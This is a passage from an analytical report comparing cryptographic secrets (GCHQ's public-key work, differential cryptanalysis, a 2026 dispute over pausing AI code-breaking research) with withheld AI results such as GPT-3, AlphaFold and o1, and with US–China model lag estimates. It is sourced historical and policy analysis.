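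James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. In a history he wrote in 1987, he credited a wartime American report about a telephone system in which the listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. Ellis was an engineer and could not find the mathematics to make his idea practical. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem from a colleague and reportedly solved it in an evening, using prime numbers. Malcolm Williamson followed in January 1974 with a different method, and wrote down a simpler version in August 1976.

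An example with small numbers shows how the simpler version works. Two people agree in public on the numbers 2 and 11. Each picks a secret number, raises 2 to that power, and announces the remainder after dividing by 11. The first picks 3 and announces 8, because 2³ is 8. The second picks 4 and announces 5, because 2⁴ is 16. The first person then computes 5³ and the second computes 8⁴. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and that is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, but would need one of the secret numbers to compute the key. Guessing one is easy here but impractical when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

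### The same ideas in the open

University researchers knew nothing of this work. In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed as a class project a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. His instructor didn't see the point, and a journal rejected his first paper. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*. It set out the idea of public keys and the same key exchange as Williamson's memo, but left open how to build a full encryption system. By April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had found such a system, now called RSA after their initials, which was essentially the same as Cocks's.

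| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A working system based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
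| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, August 1990 | about 16 years |

The first three gaps roughly measure how long outsiders were delayed. The third overstates the delay, because Williamson's simpler version came only three months before the Stanford paper. He had held it back partly because he had begun to doubt the whole approach.

Secrecy seems to have slowed GCHQ too. After Diffie and Hellman published the problem, the MIT group solved it in about five months. GCHQ took nearly four years to reach Cocks's solution, because few people there had heard of the problem and fewer still were number theorists. If Ellis had published in 1970, somebody would probably have found a working system well before 1977.

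Britain also gained little from its lead. GCHQ made almost no use of the discoveries, while Stanford and MIT patented theirs and American companies built products on them. GCHQ made its work public only in December 1997, three weeks after Ellis died.

### Sixteen years of silence on differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's designers found a powerful way to test ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which traces how differences between two inputs affect the outputs. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, apparently knew the technique already. IBM made DES resistant to it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the reasons for the design secret.

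Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained why in an IBM journal in 1994. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and that would have weakened the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries".

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented differential cryptanalysis at a conference in August 1990. They found that it easily broke several published ciphers. DES resisted it surprisingly well but became much weaker when they changed small details of its design, which strongly suggested that somebody had already known about the technique.

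Secrecy did less harm at home than at GCHQ in one respect, because everyone who used DES benefited from the secret without knowing it. But other American designers could not learn from it. IBM and the NSA would not explain their design choices, so critics suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness in the cipher. A Senate committee investigated in 1978 and largely cleared the agency, but the suspicion continued.

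### Why one secret lasted so much longer

Demand is part of the answer. By the mid-1970s, anyone thinking about computer networks could see that strangers would need to exchange keys, and a solution would bring fame and perhaps money. Fewer outsiders had a reason to spend years attacking ciphers, and until DES appeared they had few serious modern ciphers to attack.

The two discoveries also took different skills. The mathematics behind RSA was in textbooks, so a good mathematician who heard the question could answer it quickly, as Cocks did. Code-breaking relied more on experience with many ciphers, and most people with that experience worked for governments. University researchers had to build up this tacit knowledge for themselves.

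DES probably helped to hide the technique. IBM had built the cipher to withstand it, so researchers who studied DES were less likely to discover it. The technique was easier to discover by studying ciphers whose designers had never heard of it, such as one that a Japanese company published in 1987.

Two cases are too few to show how much each of these mattered. They are also a biased sample, because historians can only date a secret if somebody later rediscovered it and whoever had kept it then admitted to doing so. A technique that an agency has hidden successfully since 1974 would not be in the table. The date of open publication also doesn't show when a rival agency discovered the technique. Soviet code-breakers may have known about differential cryptanalysis long before 1990, in which case the secrecy delayed academics but not the Soviets.

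### American attempts at restraint, 1977 to 1982

The NSA did not want open research to close these gaps. Its director, Bobby Inman, argued in 1979 that published work could lead foreign governments to replace codes the agency was reading, and could expose weaknesses in American ones. Over five years, officials tried several ways to restrain researchers.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its publications and conferences on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. This first attempt at restriction may not have been official, since the agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers worried about students who were due to speak at a conference at Cornell that October, so Hellman, whom the university could defend more easily, read their papers while they stood beside him.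 MIT delayed sending out copies of the RSA paper for several months, although *Scientific American* had already described the system and offered the paper to readers. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to make private researchers seek approval before publishing.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act after applying for a patent on an encryption device. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within two months. Inman later attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake. A group of inventors in Seattle, who had no university to support them, waited about six months for the government to lift the secrecy order on their voice scrambler.

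Funding gave the government another way to control research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He objected, fearing that the agency could then classify his results, and the foundation relented.

Voluntary review lasted longest. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency objected to few. In January 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, suggested similar reviews in other fields, and scientists protested.

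None of these measures kept an important result out of print for more than a few months. Voluntary review probably did the least harm in the United States, but it depended on American authors' goodwill and did not cover foreign ones. Biham and Shamir were in Israel when they published the technique the NSA had most wanted to protect.

### The dispute of December 2026

AI has revived the dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026)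 adds that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that all three had, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The sources also described proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and companies would limit what customers could do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

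In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The statement did not mention a pause.

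#### The case for the NSA's request

The agency has not explained the request publicly, but officials have given some of the reasons. According to VandeHei, one fear is that China could steal the work from companies that are responsible for their own security. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A leaked method could therefore expose messages sent years ago.

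Replacing encryption is also slow. A presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A state has a stronger case for withholding a code-breaking method than for withholding most AI research, because a rival could use the method immediately while defenders would need years to respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

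#### How much time secrecy could buy

The delay may be short, since the joint statement describes two companies independently making discoveries of this kind within a few months. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that held for cryptography, secrecy would delay Chinese laboratories by about three months, while the first federal deadline is about four years away. The delay could be longer if Chinese laboratories have less computing power for the problem, or if the American findings depended on unusual expertise.

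Officials have also revealed that there is something to find, whereas GCHQ's researchers kept even the question secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Eight large technology companies backed the call for faster replacement (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The government could hardly have asked everyone to hurry without giving a reason, but foreign laboratories heard that reason too.

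*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

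The history of public-key cryptography suggests that others can soon rediscover a secret, but differential cryptanalysis shows that a secret about code-breaking can last much longer. That secret lasted partly because few outsiders had the necessary experience. If AI models now provide much of that experience to any laboratory that can train or run them, rediscovery should be quicker than it was in the 1970s.

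#### What a pause costs at home

Pausing research differs from keeping a finding secret, because a laboratory that stops looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about the next one. IBM and the NSA kept studying ciphers after 1974 and used what they knew to strengthen DES. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that restrictions could leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. A small team working with the NSA would avoid some of that harm, much as American physicists in 1940 kept circulating withheld papers among themselves.

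Such a team would have to trust the agency, whose job includes breaking codes as well as protecting them. Castro recalls the 2013 revelations that the NSA had secretly influenced an American encryption standard. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew of the new weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He also understands that those told the details are sworn to secrecy, and academic cryptographers have said little about the unpublished findings.

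Anthropic set a less restrictive precedent the same week. It showed a separate theoretical result in cryptography to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it on 30 November, Matishak and Martin report. That approach suits a result with no practical use for attackers better than one that could help them break working systems.

Clearances would also divide the laboratories' staff, many of whom are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The other said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, most of the 90 days by which Chinese models are thought to trail.

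## Four AI results whose details were withheld

Intelligence agencies could hide that they had made a discovery in cryptography, but AI laboratories usually announce their results to attract customers, investors and recruits. They usually withhold only part of what others would need to repeat the work. In four well-known cases since 2020, the dates of the announcement and the first rival results are known, so the months between them are easy to count. That count is an upper limit on how long withholding details delayed research abroad, because rivals would have needed some of that time to build and train a model even if they had received everything on the first day.

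### GPT-3: a published method and private weights

OpenAI published a paper in May 2020 describing the design and training of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The company withheld the weights, training code and dataset, and sold access to the model over the internet.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed, using public records and the views of about 30 experts. In December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, Google's London laboratory DeepMind finished a better model called Gopher, but it did not describe Gopher publicly until a year later.

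Meta was the first to successfully replicate GPT-3, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B's average accuracy across 14 tests was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, and approved researchers could download its weights. That August, Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI announced GLM-130B, which Cottier thinks was probably better than GPT-3. Chinese companies had already built at least two other models of similar design and scale without trying to copy GPT-3.

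Meta had a trained model about 11 weeks after starting the project and published about four months later. It must therefore have started some 16 months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, so it did not spend most of those 23 months working around OpenAI's secrecy. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed Meta by only two weeks.

Smaller groups lost more time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that the missing code delayed that model by two months, and that lacking a large enough dataset and the tools to prepare one delayed it by another month. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks that publishing all of these settings generally saves a replicator about 8% of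 the computing cost.

The main obstacle was compute. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million in total, including trial runs. The corresponding estimates for Meta are $1.7 million and $6 million, lower partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. In a typical project of this kind, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries. Most university groups could not have trained such a model no matter how much OpenAI had published.

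DeepMind and Google already had the compute, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they didn't know that models like GPT-3 would be so useful or that making them larger would improve them so predictably. He estimates that if OpenAI had withheld the GPT-3 paper and its earlier research on scale, another group would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is one of the few direct estimates of how long withholding an AI paper would delay other groups, and he acknowledges that it depends heavily on his own judgment.

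OpenAI might not have gained even those six months if it had still sold the model. Excitement about GPT-3 grew most when early users began showing what it could do, and Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that most accelerated the development of similar models. He also estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months and that DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher by nine. He thinks both delays slowed others significantly, but does not estimate by how much.

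### AlphaFold 2: working from an outline

Proteins fold into shapes that largely determine what they do, and finding a shape by experiment can take years. On 30 November 2020, the organisers of a prediction contest announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as experiments. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference but had not yet published a full description or the code.

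Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington tried different ways of combining the ideas in that outline. They posted their own program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, between six and seven months after the announcement. It was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. On 15 July the two groups published their papers in *Science* and *Nature*, and DeepMind released its code.

DeepMind's paper closed the remaining gap, so nobody knows how long outsiders would have taken to close it themselves. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades, and the experimental structures needed for training were public. The conference outline probably saved the laboratory months of trying unpromising ideas, much as the Smyth Report spared Soviet engineers some of the alternatives the Americans had already tried.

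### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off, described the method in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number and type of predictions. Many protested, and DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use six months after publication. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) dates the terms of that release to 9 November 2024.

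By then several groups had rebuilt the model from the paper. The Chinese company Baidu described its version, HelixFold3, in August 2024. Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, released Chai-1 in September, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Protenix in January 2025, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026).

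These models were roughly equally good. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) compared Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on six measures of accuracy. Protenix led on four and Boltz-1 on two, mostly by small margins. They did less well on antibodies, which are hard to model and valuable as medicines. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reported a test on newly published antibody structures. Chai-1 gave an acceptable prediction for 17% of them, Boltz-1 for 25%, and Protenix-v1, a later ByteDance model, for 50%.

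In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1, which it described as the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 under the same limits on training data, model size and computing budget, across a range of tests. So outsiders took about four months to build something similar and 21 months to surpass the original on equal terms. Academic researchers could read DeepMind's code for the last 15 of those months, so secrecy probably explains little of the later wait.

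### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. The company did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that users also could not see o1's reasoning steps.

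DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, it released the finished model, R1, with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. On the 2025 competition, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. They were also close in programming contests, but o1 answered 47% of factual questions correctly and R1 answered 30%.

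#### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that it had already trained on web pages and e-books. It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In each training step, the model attempted 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, 16 times each. Software checked its final answers against known answers or ran its code. The model received a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its work in the required format, but saw no worked solutions.

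An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turned these rewards into a score for each attempt:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones and less likely to produce attempts like the wrong ones. If only one attempt were correct, it would score about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect.

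If all 16 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. Subbarao Kambhampati, who refereed the paper for *Nature*, explained this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, normally needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO saves compute by using the group's average instead.

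Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work. But it also mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning. Most came from R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten.
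2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of checkable problems and ordinary requests. For the ordinary requests, other models judged how helpful and safe the answers were.

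The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days on 512 chips. DeepSeek put the total cost, including data preparation, at $294,000. That excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A well-funded laboratory with a strong base model could easily afford to copy o1's approach once it knew what to do.

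#### How DeepSeek caught up so quickly

DeepSeek had published part of the method, the GRPO algorithm, in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In that paper, GRPO modestly raised a small model's score on competition mathematics, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The paper did not show that a much larger model, trained for thousands of steps, would begin to reason at length.

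DeepSeek also tested whether the method works without help from o1. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model solved 18.1% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. So a model can improve greatly without seeing o1's reasoning, although this one remained far weaker than R1.

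OpenAI's announcement probably helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked and that reinforcement learning was central to it, but it did not give the details. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using a search procedure like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but neither worked well enough at scale. These failures suggest that DeepSeek was searching for a method rather than following OpenAI's.

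The more contentious explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed this. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, works when that model's reasoning is visible. In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training on R1's outputs, while one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek reported that o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

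DeepSeek answered the charge by telling *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added any on purpose. *Nature* published its version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in September.

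Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who peer-reviewed the paper, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but other labs' attempts to replicate R1 had persuaded him that the recipe could probably work without them.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check its denial, which covers only reasoning examples. If the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, as DeepSeek says, any OpenAI text in its training data came from models older than o1. That text may have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but it could not have contained o1's reasoning.

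On this evidence, independent work and the news of o1's success probably explain most of DeepSeek's speed. Other Chinese companies had made similar progress. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi 1.5 on the same day as R1. American companies have since accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale (see section 8).

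### Comparing the four cases

The table counts from each announcement to the first results of similar quality, and gives later ones where they add something.

| Result | Published | Withheld | Who caught up, and when | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with training details | Weights, code and dataset | DeepMind (Britain), 7 months; Meta (US), 23 months; Tsinghua and Zhipu AI (China), about 26 months | Building on the published method, given enough compute |
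| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Contest results and an outline | Full method and code, until July 2021 | University of Washington (US), close after 6 to 7 months | Independent work from the outline |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper | Code and weights, until November 2024 | Baidu (China) and Chai Discovery (US), close after about 4 months; ByteDance (China), close after 8 and ahead after 21 | Rebuilding from the paper |
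| o1, September 2024 | Test results and the general approach | Training method and reasoning steps | DeepSeek (China), 4 months | Independent work, plus news that the approach succeeded |

OpenAI disclosed least about o1, yet DeepSeek matched it sooner than anyone matched GPT-3. Disclosure is evidently only one influence on how quickly others catch up. DeepSeek had a suitable algorithm and base model when it needed them, while in 2020 few groups had the money to build a model of GPT-3's size or had seen a reason to.

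Secrecy delayed other groups by less than the times in the table. If OpenAI had published its recipe for o1, DeepSeek would still have had to prepare problems, train the model and test it. DeepSeek could have avoided some failed experiments, but it would have saved less than the four months it took in total. The AlphaFold 3 paper had already described the method, so the missing code probably delayed a strong group by weeks or a few months.

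American researchers outside OpenAI had to wait for the o1 method too. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) noted that, before R1, research on reasoning models had no founding paper and had to rely on blog posts that might mislead. Sun thought that almost all 2025 research on training language models by reinforcement learning might owe something to R1. American academics therefore learned much of the method from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, after OpenAI had kept it secret.

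OpenAI still gained from its short lead. When R1 appeared, o1 cost $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while R1 cost $2.19. Interconnects attributed part of o1's price to the lack of a competitor. A few months without a competitor can justify secrecy for a company even if they make little difference to the balance between countries.

Several groups in the United States and China did much the same work to rebuild AlphaFold 3. Some of this effort was still useful, since the MIT group went on to release Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to a protein.

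### Secrets that may have held

As with the cryptographic discoveries, the sample leaves out secrets that nobody has matched. Suppose laboratories withhold ten results, and after two years rivals have matched six of them, each after 6 months. The average delay is 6 months for those six but at least 13 months for all ten, because the other four have already gone unmatched for 24 months. Small improvements in training are also missing from the record, since a laboratory may never announce them and outsiders may never learn they exist.

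The times were also shorter because GPT-3 and AlphaFold were famous, and many groups wanted a model like them. A less obvious method might stay secret longer, as differential cryptanalysis did. Announcement dates, on the other hand, can make the times look too long, because laboratories can match a result privately long before they announce it. By those dates, Gopher would be about a year and a half behind GPT-3 instead of seven months.

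A better test is a recent method that its makers have kept secret and many others want. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE, a system for designing drugs. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* gives the company's main figure, that IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together when they differ greatly from those in its training data. The company also reported that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods.

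Isomorphic's 27-page report explains very little about how its system works. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is building open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called the system a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, described the company's models as "profoundly different" from others and had no plans to reveal how they work.

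Outsiders disagreed about whether they would need private data to match Isomorphic's results. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to pharmaceutical companies' private data. If that data made the difference, rivals could know the whole method and still get worse results. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making progress with public data.

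Five months later, the OpenDDE project at Aureka AI Research released an open model and reported that it predicts structures about as accurately as IsoDDE. OpenDDE gave an acceptable prediction for 66% of the new antibody structures that most earlier models failed on. Its developers built on Protenix-v1 and another open system, made a central part of the network about three times as large as AlphaFold 3's, and trained the model mostly on 400 chips. They may have reached similar results without discovering Isomorphic's methods.

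OpenDDE has not fully caught up with IsoDDE. Its developers' own chart still shows IsoDDE ahead on antibodies, and the July release does not predict binding strength, although they plan to add it. That part of IsoDDE's lead may therefore have lasted ten months so far. Isomorphic has also built other versions of IsoDDE with different data, including some for drug-industry partners, and has not published how well they perform.

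## How Chinese laboratories stayed close as American ones published less

The cases in section 7 each concern a single result. Since 2023 the leading American laboratories have also become more secretive generally, especially about how they train their best models. By most general measures, Chinese models have stayed between four and seven months behind American ones, although we would expect the gap to have widened if this secrecy slowed research abroad. There is more than one plausible reason why it hasn't.

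### What the laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, was much less informative than its GPT-3 paper. It gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions.

Google DeepMind became stricter later. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that publishing had become harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth releasing. One researcher couldn't imagine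 the company "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and laboratories everywhere, including OpenAI and its Chinese rivals, built on it.

DeepMind told the newspaper that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz's summary. That total is weak evidence of how much it withholds, because a laboratory can publish 300 papers and keep back the five that rivals most want. A more useful count would be the number of methods in each year's best models that their developers had publicly described.

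### How to measure a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Averaging raw scores would be misleading, since benchmarks differ in difficulty and developers don't report all of them for every model. The index instead gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best predict the scores people have observed:

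expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

The lag can then be calculated in two ways. Looking back, one asks how long ago American models were as capable as the best Chinese model is today. Looking forward, one asks how long Chinese models will take to become as capable as the best American model is today. If both sides improve at steady rates:

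months behind, looking back = 12 × gap in points / points the leader gains per year

months behind, looking forward = 12 × gap in points / points the follower gains per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a Chinese model 7 points behind would match the American frontier of 6 months earlier. If Chinese models gained only 10 points a year, they would need 8.4 months to reach today's American level, and American models would have improved further by then. Most published figures compare Chinese models with past American ones, because estimating how long Chinese models will take to catch up requires a forecast.

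Real progress comes in jumps, so the two sides of these formulas are not always equal. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The difference probably arises because a new American model can add several points to the gap in a day.

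#### How far behind was Kimi K3?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), written the next day, estimated in several ways how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. The table compares Epoch's index with one from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Method | Epoch's index | Artificial Analysis index |
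|---|---|---|
| Looking back, from Kimi K3 to the American models just above and below it | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Looking back, between trend lines for the two countries | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Looking forward, until Chinese models match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | 11 months (range 8.7 to 14.4) | not estimated |

The forward estimate is the least certain because Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was preliminary and scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's version of the index. Moonshot's trend line, which is steeper than the Chinese average, would reach the level of Mythos Preview after 8.6 months.

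The two indexes disagree because they test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong in both but weaker elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an American model released seven months earlier. It scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

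Later figures are harder to use. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages cannot simply be converted into months, because on a test that models have almost solved, the last 3% may take longer than the 10% before it. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a possible future gap of up to nine months.

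All these comparisons also leave out models that laboratories use only internally. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. scaling01 suspects that American companies are holding back their most capable models. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in capability. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, replicating its rivals' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps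 the one with more.

#### Inventing

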